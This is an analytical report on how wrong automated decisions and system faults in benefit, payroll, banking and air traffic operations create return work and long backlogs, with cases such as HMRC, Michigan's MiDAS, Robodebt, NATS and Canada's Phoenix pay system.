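HMRC restored a simplified version of the payroll check on 29 October and trained the temporary staff to carry it out, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). By mid-November it had reinstated the 5,327 payments. HMRC could presumably have simplified the check in the spring instead of postponing it. The simpler version was less thorough and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, so it may have cleared some people who had left, but using it in the spring would have kept thousands of others out of the queue.

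HMRC also set up a dedicated telephone team and gave claimants four more weeks to reply. These measures and the telephone confirmations raised the number of enquiries closed from a few hundred a week to about 5,000 in the first week of November. By the end of December, HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour. It could not tell the auditors how long claimants had waited on average for their payments to resume. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

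HMRC opened no new enquiries for the four months from November to the end of February, and it set aside about 14,700 matches it had already received.

In the relaunch of March 2026, claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a decision. Staff check payroll records first. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes claimants in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and also cases where the child was born after the absence. The first letter contains at most 15 questions, and only people who may be covered by the withdrawal agreement then receive the long form.

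HMRC also limited new enquiries to 50 a week, raising the limit to 100 in the second half of April. During this period a separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff called and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. The limit reduces the harm an undetected fault can do. In 2025, HMRC took about five weeks after the scale-up to recognise the problem, and in that time it opened about 16,200 enquiries, compared with the 250 it would have opened at 50 a week.

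But a low limit delays the savings. At 100 a week, the 14,700 postponed matches alone would take almost three years. HMRC based its savings forecast on finding 75,000 ineligible claims in five years, which would require almost 600 enquiries a week if half the claims it investigates are ineligible. According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July, while the two limits would have allowed only about 1,800. By September it had ended the trial phase and made the programme part of its normal operations.

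By late July HMRC had closed only about 650 of the new enquiries. The other 3,450 may not be a backlog, because claimants who do not reply now have two months before HMRC decides. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compares favourably with 39% in the first rollout. However, the 39% includes people whom the payroll check cleared after HMRC had suspended their benefit, and HMRC now removes such people before opening an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's share was about 51%, so the early results do not show that the enquiries themselves have become more accurate. The relaunch's share may still rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who never replied.

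### What the pilot could and could not predict

The National Audit Office concluded that using travel data was worth trying and that the experience should not deter HMRC from similar experiments. The savings support this view. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. This was less than the £128 million it had assumed for 2025–26 because it found about 9,500 ineligible claims instead of the 20,475 it had planned for. The saving per ineligible claim was about £6,300, almost exactly what HMRC had assumed.

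The pilot gave a good estimate of how much money was at stake. It used a random sample, in which 1.1% of claimants were ineligible. Across 6.9 million families, that would be about 77,000, close to the 75,000 in HMRC's forecast.

The pilot's 61%, by contrast, measured the precision of the enquiries, which depended on the whole process: the 12-month search, the experienced staff, the payroll check and the demand for documents. HMRC changed all of these in the rollout. Chance cannot explain the drop, because the pilot's comparable figure of 54% came from more than 4,000 matches and has a sampling error of only about 1.5 percentage points.

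A pilot with 85 new enquiries a week also could not show what would happen to telephone lines and decisions at 5,000 a week. HMRC would have had to estimate that separately, by multiplying the planned number of enquiries by the calls and staff hours each one needed.

Pilots can also miss problems that affect small groups. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the problem to show. That is true if nobody looked at those cases separately. If someone had, and 90% of the claimants had been eligible, as in the rollout, even 50 cases would have been enough to show a clear difference from the national figure of 39%. The payroll check may have hidden the problem by removing many of these claimants before HMRC opened an enquiry.

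HMRC could have tested the new process on a few hundred matches and waited for the results before scaling up. In a trial of 300 matches, about 65 people would have lost their payments even though a simple payroll check could have cleared them. With a month for replies and some time for decisions, the trial might have taken two or three months, compared with the four-month pause after the failed rollout. The National Audit Office recommends the more modest step of reassessing the risks, costs and benefits whenever the planned staff are unavailable.

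Marks now expects the programme to save less than the roughly £350 million the government announced in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering a longer search period, this time deliberately and with safeguards against absences that predate the claim. The 2024 pilot is little help in predicting how accurate that would be, because it covered only 12 months of travel.

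## How do lockouts and wrong decisions create more work?

After HM Revenue and Customs stopped child benefit for 23,794 people, it handled almost as many telephone calls about the programme. A forecast of new claims leaves out such work, because it depends on how many earlier cases went wrong. If a share p of finished cases comes back, then:

total work = new arrivals / (1 − p)

The first round of returns is p times the new arrivals, the second is p times the first, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives the formula. The table applies it to an office that receives 80 new cases a day and can finish 100.

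| Share of finished cases that comes back | Total work per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | room for 20 more |
| 10% | 89 | room for 11 more |
| 20% | 100 | no room |
| 25% | 107 | backlog grows |

In the last row, staff would have to finish 107 cases a day to keep up, although the number of new applicants is the same as in the first row. Staff finish 100 cases a day, 25 of those return, and 80 new ones arrive, so the backlog grows by five a day. This is less than the shortfall of seven because only finished cases can come back. A busier office can absorb fewer returns. One that receives 90 new cases a day reaches its limit when 10% come back.

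The formula treats a returned case as the same amount of work as a new one. Fixing a missing attachment takes less time, and a contested appeal can take far more. If each return takes three times as long as a new case, a return share of only 10% also produces 107 cases' worth of work.

The British management consultant John Seddon calls such work "failure demand", which he defines as demand caused by a "failure to do something or do something right for the customer". He contrasts it with "value demand", the requests that a service exists to meet. Failure demand is broader than p, because it includes calls from people asking what has happened to an unfinished case.

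### Why lockouts lead to repeated attempts

In a lockout, someone with a right to an account or service cannot use it and cannot easily prove that right. The proof often has to go through the same channel that has failed. The form for restoring an online account may be inside the account, and documents that would end a hold may join the backlog that is prolonging it. If the notice with instructions goes to an old address, the person may learn of the problem only when a payment fails to arrive. They then call, and if nobody answers, they call again or file a second application. Others turn to a slower channel, as people in California did when they could not pass the online identity check.

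A lockout can generate many calls even when the correction takes only minutes. Bridge Michigan's *400K unemployment claims now flagged in Michigan fraud investigation* described a claimant whose payments had been on hold since mid-May 2020. He telephoned the state agency 225 times on 1 June. When a staff member later confirmed that the agency had his documents, she released the account within three minutes. Nearly all of his calls were attempts to reach someone who could do this, though one case cannot show how common the problem was.

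Calls about unfinished cases can also keep a backlog growing after its original cause has gone. Suppose that 5% of the people in the backlog call each day at the office in the table with a 10% return share, and that a call takes a tenth as long as a case. With a backlog of 1,000, the calls take as much staff time as five cases a day, and the office can still catch up. At about 2,200, the calls use up all the spare capacity. Any larger backlog keeps growing, even though the office could easily handle its normal work.

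### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015 MiDAS decided many fraud cases without any staff involvement. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, describes how it did this.

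MiDAS compared what employers said they had paid with what claimants had declared. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14. If no reply came, the system recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. The questionnaire contained no warning of this. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant said the error was unintentional.

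Claimants then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and it could collect the debt from their tax refunds and wages. Staff handled some cases themselves, but they followed the same decision rules.

The agency created some of the discrepancies itself. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. A person might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job, and truthfully report no earnings for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned about $460 a week while claiming benefits.

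Many of the notices went where people were unlikely to see them. MiDAS posted questionnaires to claimants' online accounts and alerted them by email. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, relying on the plaintiffs' allegations, the system reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to dormant accounts. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her account in May 2014, and the fraud finding followed a year later, with a demand for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had chosen to receive paper letters, which went to an address she had left.

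The agency said in its defence that claimants had a duty to check their accounts and keep their addresses up to date. A lawyer quoted in Northern Express recalled asking a caseworker why the agency sent its later collection notices by post, and being told that people were not looking at their online accounts. Courts have not settled whether the notices were adequate. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw), a federal appeals court found in 2023 that the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The court gave two agency supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutional.

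### The appeals and the re-review

Few people challenged these findings at the time. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that 4,955 fraud cases from the period were resolved through appeals, while claimants had not appealed another 62,784. Only about 7% of the findings came back through appeals. A manager who took that as the share of findings that would come back would have thought the system was working well. Consultants who reported on MiDAS in 2014 mostly praised its efficiency.

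The state later reviewed all 62,784 cases:

| How the agency originally decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,100 fraud findings, or 70%. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from the first 22,427 cases it reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). In most of the reversals, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so neither figure is the share of people who had been paid correctly. The system could not judge intent, so it treated mistakes as fraud and multiplied the debts.

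Cases involving an investigator were reversed far less often, but 44% is still a high rate. Both groups of cases started from the same flags and questionnaires, and investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the difference in reversal rates does not measure how much human review helped.

The cases that did reach a judge took a lot of time. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state's appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings. They reversed, dismissed or modified the others, or sent them back to the agency for another decision. Fraud hearings were supposed to take place in person, so even a case that the judge dismissed on the day required a scheduled hearing, paperwork and time off work.

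Fraud findings were probably a minority of the 26,000 cases, since fewer than 5,000 fraud findings were resolved on appeal in the whole period. The backlog also included ordinary disputes about benefits, in which judges upheld the agency 21% of the time. The move to the new computer system caused some of these disputes. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes records that disappeared in the transfer and faxed documents that MiDAS could not read. In one case, a hearings supervisor had to return an appeal to the agency because nobody could reproduce the original decision. By September 2014, tasks left over from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload.

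As early as April 2014, a judge attributed a false fraud finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS, and other judges made similar comments that summer. But each appeal corrected only one claimant's record and left the rule in place for everyone else. The agency did not switch off the automatic decisions until August 2015, about 16 months after the April ruling.

The telephone system added to the work. People who rang the collections unit about an appeal had to hang up and dial customer service because the agency did not transfer calls between its freephone numbers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Telephone access was still poor several years later. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello state UIA is lousy at detecting fraud and answering calls* (2020) cites an audit of calls from 2018 and 2019, in which 28% of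 callers sent to the customer service queue hung up.

Undoing the findings took much longer than making them. Agency records show MiDAS completing steps in Mendyk's case within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. Staff began the review in 2016 and finished it in August 2017. They reviewed 14,454 cases in the first four months of 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Because they had no list of the wrong decisions, they also had to reread the roughly 18,700 findings they upheld. The state began refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

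### Robodebt in Australia

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits service, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Before 2015, staff investigated selected mismatches, often by asking employers for payroll details. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department instead asked recipients to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they could not, software spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

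Without the manual checks, the department went from opening about 20,000 cases a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. The government said in early 2017 that about one recipient in five explained the discrepancy and owed nothing. At 20,000 letters a week, about 4,000 people a week would have had to show that they owed nothing, roughly ten times the number of cases the department had previously opened each week.

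Many people who received Robodebt letters needed to speak to somebody. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017), in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, found that the first letters left out the department's dedicated helpline number. Callers had to try Centrelink's general lines, which were already overloaded. In 2016–17, about 55 million calls to Centrelink got a busy signal, up from about 29 million the year before. These figures cover all of Centrelink's business and include repeat calls, so they don't show how much of the increase came from Robodebt.

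As in Michigan, reviews did not stop the scheme because they changed only individual cases. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the department did not appeal against these decisions, but corrected the debts of people who won and kept calculating other people's debts in the same way. The government did not concede that such a debt was invalid until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

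By then the department had hundreds of thousands of debts to undo. In the 2021 judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, Justice Bernard Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a settlement that included legal costs. In 2025, almost six years after the concession, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

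### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

An organisation that overlooks return work may also cut the staff who deal with it. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Workers said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

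In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

Even if the bot removed 2,000 calls, as the bank claimed, that reduction does not seem enough to justify the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours. The calls would have taken up that much time only if each required about 50 minutes, including the work afterwards. The bank may have been counting other savings.

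The reversal does not show that the bot failed, because calls could have risen for unrelated reasons and might have risen by another 2,000 a week without it. The bot may also have created some of the calls, if customers it could not help rang back to reach a person. A system that counts every call ending with the bot as a call avoided would record those customers as successes. To separate these explanations, the bank would need to follow each customer for some days after the first call. The union says that the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so outsiders cannot do this.

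### Repair work by caseworkers

Some of the extra work never appears as a returned case, because staff correct for a faulty tool while still working on the case. Saxena and Guha (2023) call this repair work in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a two-year study of a Wisconsin child welfare agency in which they observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members.

Caseworkers there had to use CANS, a tool that began as a 104-item questionnaire for describing a foster child's needs. The state had turned it into an algorithm that also recommended mental health services and the level of foster care, and set foster parents' pay. When a child's behaviour improved, the score fell, which reduced the foster parents' pay. When the tool recommended a type of home that had no vacancy, caseworkers needed a score that matched an available home. They therefore adjusted the answers to keep children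 in stable homes, and experienced staff taught newcomers how to do it without attracting attention.

These adjustments created more work elsewhere. Exaggerated scores led to some children receiving therapy they did not need, and the agency had to pay for it. Another algorithm, meant to identify children at risk of sex trafficking, referred more cases to a specialist team that received no additional staff, so the most serious cases got less attention.

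Repair work raises the time each case takes, which the return formula does not include. In the office with 80 new cases a day and a 10% return share, 13% more time per case would use up all the spare capacity. Saxena and Guha did not measure hours, however, and the 2026 interviews with US Department of Veterans Affairs employees about their automated claims tool do not give a number of hours either. Software also did not cause all of the repair work that Saxena and Guha describe. One programme director compared adjusting CANS to the way staff had always interpreted contradictory policies, and a paper form with the same link between need and pay would have created the same temptation.

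The Wisconsin agency also had a tool that staff liked, which it had developed itself to track how children were recovering from trauma. The agency had invested in training, clinical supervision and regular meetings where experienced colleagues helped newer ones. This tool also took up staff time, but the agency had planned for that.

### Contact that no design can remove

Some return work is unavoidable, because an organisation could reduce its return share to zero only if it stopped checking or stopped listening to objections. An agency that pays benefits has to question some claims, and the people it questions have to answer. Appeals bring out facts that nobody had given the agency. Some people who appeal are also wrong, and the state upheld more than half of the Michigan findings that had involved an investigator.

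Michigan's interim review gives some idea of how much was avoidable. Among the reversals in cases that had involved staff, 72% came from averaging quarterly wages, and in another 5% the claimant had not been overpaid. In 7.5%, the information was on file but had arrived after the decision. In 15%, the agency reversed its finding because it learned something new from the claimant. The agency had to talk to that last group in any case, but could have done so before accusing anyone. To avoid the averaging errors, staff would also have had to ask employers for weekly wages, and the agency says employers often did not comply.

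Questioning claimants before deciding whether they committed fraud takes more staff time at the start. Michigan treated a failure to reply as fraud, so its staff did not have to talk to claimants who did not respond, and for almost two years this seemed to save work. Since 2015 trained staff have made the fraud decisions. Under a 2017 settlement, the agency also sends its findings by both post and email, tries to obtain weekly wage figures, and delays collection while an appeal is pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

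## Why can one fault stop a whole operation, and why does the backlog outlast it?

Wrong decisions create extra work case by case, but a fault in a system that every case passes through can stop all the cases at once. The fault becomes a cascading failure when it also overloads or stops other parts of the process.

Faults often spread because later steps have to wait for an earlier one. If the software that reads applications fails, the staff who assess them soon run out of work, then receive several days' applications together when the software restarts. People and programs that get no answer usually try again, so demand rises when the system can handle least. Staff can switch to working by hand, but that is often many times slower.

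### The UK air traffic control failure of 2023

NATS (En Route) plc, or NERL, provides air traffic control for flights crossing UK airspace. It uses conventional software, not AI, to turn airlines' flight plans into the data controllers see on their screens. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year, this software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how that plan stopped the software.

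The software had to work out where the flight would leave UK airspace. A European system had already added waypoints, the named points that mark a route, so the software looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates and then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. Since that was impossible, the software disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan.

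The backup was mainly meant to protect against hardware faults, so it did not help with a software error. NERL's specification covered duplicate waypoint codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that requirement when it wrote the program. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination of circumstances arose.

A form of retry then kept the system down. A separate message system delivered the flight plans and removed each one from its queue only after the software had processed it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan arrived again and the software stopped again. NERL's engineers followed their escalation procedure and did not call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The company estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

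Meanwhile, staff had seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand, which they normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Staff could process about 60 plans an hour, less than a tenth of the 700 to 800 that the software handled in a typical busy hour. At peak times, the software handled about 900.

Flights did not stop immediately, because controllers had four hours of stored data. But those data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route, and staff had to spend most of their time updating flights that were already in the air. NERL and Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, therefore limited departures:

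| Time on 28 August | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | limits begin to ease |
| 18:03 | no limit |

Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The limits ended that evening, but some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and most alternative flights quickly filled up. If nine seats in ten are already sold, it takes nine days of empty seats to carry the passengers from one day's cancelled flights. Some airlines put on rescue flights to clear the backlog sooner.

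NERL estimated that a larger fallback, able to do 80% of the software's work by hand, would need about 200 more staff during the seven busiest months and cost £10.75 million a year. The review put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. NERL's previous major failure had been in December 2014, almost nine years earlier. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the extra staff, because they could not have prevented all the disruption and might not have helped in a different kind of failure. NERL also argued that entering so many plans by hand would cause more errors, and that airlines file more changes during a disruption, which adds to the manual work.

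The review panel accepted that a full manual backup was not justified, but asked NERL to look for smaller improvements. It also thought the software should have been able to set the faulty plan aside and continue with the others. NERL replied that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many.

### Overload that sustains itself

NERL's software worked normally again once engineers had removed the faulty plan, but some systems stay overloaded after the original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues call this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), a paper on systems in which many computers work together over a network. A trigger such as a brief surge in demand overloads the system, and a feedback loop then keeps it overloaded.

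*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. After a brief slowdown, its replies arrive too late, so the programs that sent the requests give up waiting and send them again. The server now receives 560 requests a second, more than it can handle, so its replies stay late and the retries continue even after the cause of the slowdown has gone.

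The server handled 280 new requests a second before the slowdown, but it cannot recover while it receives that many. As long as every request arrives twice, new requests would have to fall below 150 a second for it to recover. The server also spends time processing requests whose senders have stopped waiting. In the single-server model in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queues stay full and the server does almost no useful work long after the trigger has gone.

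Retries are the most common way such a failure sustains itself. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of overloaded AI model servers, cites a collection of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of them. It also cites a load test of an AI model server in which retries after an eight-second wait increased the load by 35%, which would be enough to overload a server that had been running at 80% of its capacity.

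A feedback loop can also reduce capacity instead of adding work. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) uses this distinction to classify these failures. The messaging service Slack had an outage of this kind in February 2022. Its cache, a fast store of recently used data, was serving fewer requests, so more went to the database. The database became overloaded and could not supply the data needed to refill the cache.

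### How far this applies to offices

The software engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because similar problems were already known in health care, operations research and control engineering. An office can get stuck in the same way when calls about unfinished cases use up its spare capacity, as in the previous section's example. Delays can also reduce an office's capacity. A pay change becomes more complex and takes more effort when it is processed late, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026).

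But retries alone are unlikely to bring an office's throughput close to zero. A program may retry within seconds, and each retry can take as much work as the original request. People may wait days before they call, some give up, and answering a call usually takes much less time than processing a case. Late work is also less likely to be wasted, because a family still needs a benefit decision that comes two months late, while a program that has stopped waiting for a reply can't use it.

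Offices have a harder time recovering, though. Engineers can often end a retry storm by discarding the waiting requests and letting new ones in gradually. A benefits agency cannot discard its claims, so it has to work through them while new ones arrive. A shortage of spare capacity alone can therefore keep a backlog going for years.

### How long a backlog takes to clear

The time an office needs to catch up is:

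time to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − new arrivals)

An office with a backlog of 60,000 cases that can finish 1,500 a week and receives 1,000 has room for 500 old cases a week. It needs 120 weeks, or more than two years. Small changes in capacity or arrivals make a large difference:

| Situation | Capacity per week | New arrivals per week | Weeks to clear 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,500 | 1,000 | 120 |
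| 20% more capacity | 1,800 | 1,000 | 75 |
| 20% more arrivals | 1,500 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 20% less capacity | 1,200 | 1,000 | 300 |

If the office lost a third of its capacity, the backlog would never shrink.

Each week in which this office finishes nothing adds 1,000 cases, which take two weeks to clear by the same formula. An office that normally runs at 95% utilisation needs 19 weeks to recover from one lost week. These figures assume that old cases take no longer than new ones. The number of arrivals also has to include return work, which often increases after a stoppage.

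### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016 the Canadian government replaced its 40-year-old payroll software with a system called Phoenix. It also moved the payroll work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The departments lost about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The new centre had 550 positions, 460 of them for advisers. Almost immediately, some employees received too little pay, too much or none at all.

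The Office of the Auditor General of Canada counts a pay transaction as part of the backlog if the centre has not processed it within its service standard:

| Date | Backlog | Older than one year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | 410,270 | 225,739 |
| Peak between the two dates | 447,080 | 266,434 |
| 30 September 2025 | 233,653 | 155,217 |

These figures start seven years after the launch, so the backlog may have been larger before then. In September 2025 it affected more than 133,000 employees.

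Between April and September 2025 the backlog shrank by about 73,000 transactions, or 12,000 a month. This monthly drop is the number of transactions the centre finished minus the number it received, so we can use the recovery formula without knowing either number. At the same pace, clearing the remaining transactions would take another 19 months, until spring 2027.

This is probably optimistic, because the older transactions are clearing more slowly. From April 2023 to September 2025, the number of transactions less than a year old fell by 57%, while the number more than a year old fell by 31%. The government had aimed to clear everything older than a year by March 2026, but by September 2025 it was on course to miss this target, according to its own reports.

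The newest figure is 233,000 transactions on 28 January 2026, which CFJC Today's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* took from the government's website. The auditor includes some transactions that the government leaves out, so this total may not be comparable with the auditor's from four months earlier, but the two are almost the same, which suggests that progress had stopped. The government said 45% of the transactions were more than a year old in January, compared with the auditor's 66% in September.

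The centre is also likely to receive more new work, because the government plans to reduce its workforce and people who retire or lose their jobs need changes to their pay. To prepare, the government has extended the contracts of 750 to 800 temporary staff at the centre until the end of 2026, according to HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts*. These temporary staff alone outnumber the 550 positions the centre was supposed to need.

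In 2025 the government said it would expand its use of AI to clear the remaining cases. The 2026 audit's findings on the backlog do not include the number of cases AI has helped resolve. Even a modest gain would help, because the backlog shrinks whenever the centre finishes more transactions than it receives. If AI helped the centre finish an extra 3,000 transactions a month, clearing the backlog would take about 15 months instead of 19.

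The government is replacing Phoenix with a system called Dayforce, starting with three departments and agencies in 2027. In January 2026 it moved the planned completion date forward from 2034 to 2031. In May, the Auditor General warned the Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2026) that errors still in the backlog could carry over into the new system. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, has concentrated on two of the organisations that will move first. In six months it cut their backlogs by 61% and 44%, compared with 21% for all the others. It had not fully assessed whether this focus would leave the others with more and older cases.

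### Rhode Island's benefits system

Rhode Island also cut staff before confirming that a new system could do their work. Its Department of Human Services laid off staff before the 2016 launch of a computer system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Thousands of applicants then waited too long for benefits, and that December civil rights lawyers sued the state over delays to food stamps. The following February, the ACLU of Rhode Island and NCLEJ's *Settlement Announced in Lawsuit Over Food Stamp Benefit Delays* (2017) announced an agreement that required the state to process 96% of food stamp applications on time by August.

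A review for Governor Gina Raimondo supported her view that the layoffs had been a mistake, according to a Rhode Island Government press release. The state recalled some of the staff and hired temporary workers. Deloitte gave the state a $27 million credit, which helped pay for the extra staff. The governor reported that pending non-medical applications had halved since February (Rhode Island Government's *Governor Raimondo Secures $27 Million Credit from Deloitte*).

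In September 2017 the state counted more than 3,700 pending applications, 2,300 of them overdue. In October Deloitte discovered several thousand more unprocessed applications inside the system, the Associated Press reported. By mid-November the state counted more than 7,300 pending applications, over 4,300 of them overdue, according to a later Associated Press report. Much of this increase was probably applications that had been waiting all along. The earlier reports of progress were therefore unreliable too, because they left out applications that staff could not see.

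On 2 November, federal judge William Smith appointed a lawyer as special master to make sure the state complied with the settlement. The state had acknowledged "a systematic failure to comply", the Associated Press reported. It had processed about 65% of food stamp applications on time in October, but the ACLU pointed out that this figure left out overdue applications still pending. The share was 50% in November and rose above 80% in 2018, according to Fox Business' *Thousands waiting for benefits as computer woes continue*. Even then, the share was well below the agreed 96%.

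### The Dutch recovery programme

Correcting past errors can itself create a backlog that lasts for years. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to help select people for checks. It wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. After Robodebt, the Australian government could refund the amounts it had collected, but the Dutch government also promised to compensate parents for further losses, such as a lost home or income, which differ for every family.

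Parents had until the end of 2023 to register. By the end of 2025 the recovery agency had assessed all 69,000-plus registrations, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000.

Getting to that point took a lot of repeated work. The agency first made a quick check and later a full assessment. The full assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick check had not, more than a fifth of everyone who registered, according to figures published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. Only 92 parents whom the full assessment rejected were recognised after an objection. Parents can also object for other reasons, and members of parliament put total objections at 18,115 in a document published by 1848.nl. The share of parents who objected to their full assessment fell from 24% to 17% after the agency took steps to reduce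 objections (Officiële bekendmakingen).

The largest queue is now claims for losses beyond the standard compensation. Parents had submitted more than 20,000 by 1 June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 in total. A committee originally handled these claims, but at its pace they would have taken another ten to twenty years, according to a letter from the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Palmen conceded that the system had not been scalable enough to help so many parents on time.

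The government therefore directed parents in the committee's queue to two other routes. One is MijnHerstel, an online service run by the finance ministry, where parents list their losses and can expect an offer after about a month. The other is SGH, a foundation that listens to parents' stories and works out the amount. SGH takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions, but four out of five parents choose it. By July, MijnHerstel had dealt with just over 500 of its 2,300 applicants, and about 75 had signed a settlement.

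SGH had about 7,250 claims in July. In September it was finishing around 300 a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At that rate, it would need about 24 months even if nobody else applied, but the government wants every parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. Palmen said that SGH would have to finish at least 675 a month. SGH seems to have enough volunteers to help parents write down their stories, so the shortage is probably in a later stage, such as calculating losses or agreeing a settlement. In a monthly summary from mid-2026, SGH reported 7,589 certified volunteers, but only 182 more parents had completed the process than the month before.

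The programme may also have taken on too many cases. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) recounts a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that this had delayed help for actual victims. Palmen called the NRC report incorrect and incomplete. Old records show whether the tax authority sent a parent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. To settle the question, the agency would have to repeat every full assessment, and Palmen refuses to do this, partly because it would cause further delay.

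In October 2026 the government again warned that the 2027 target was at risk because objections and claims for further losses were being processed too slowly (1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026)).

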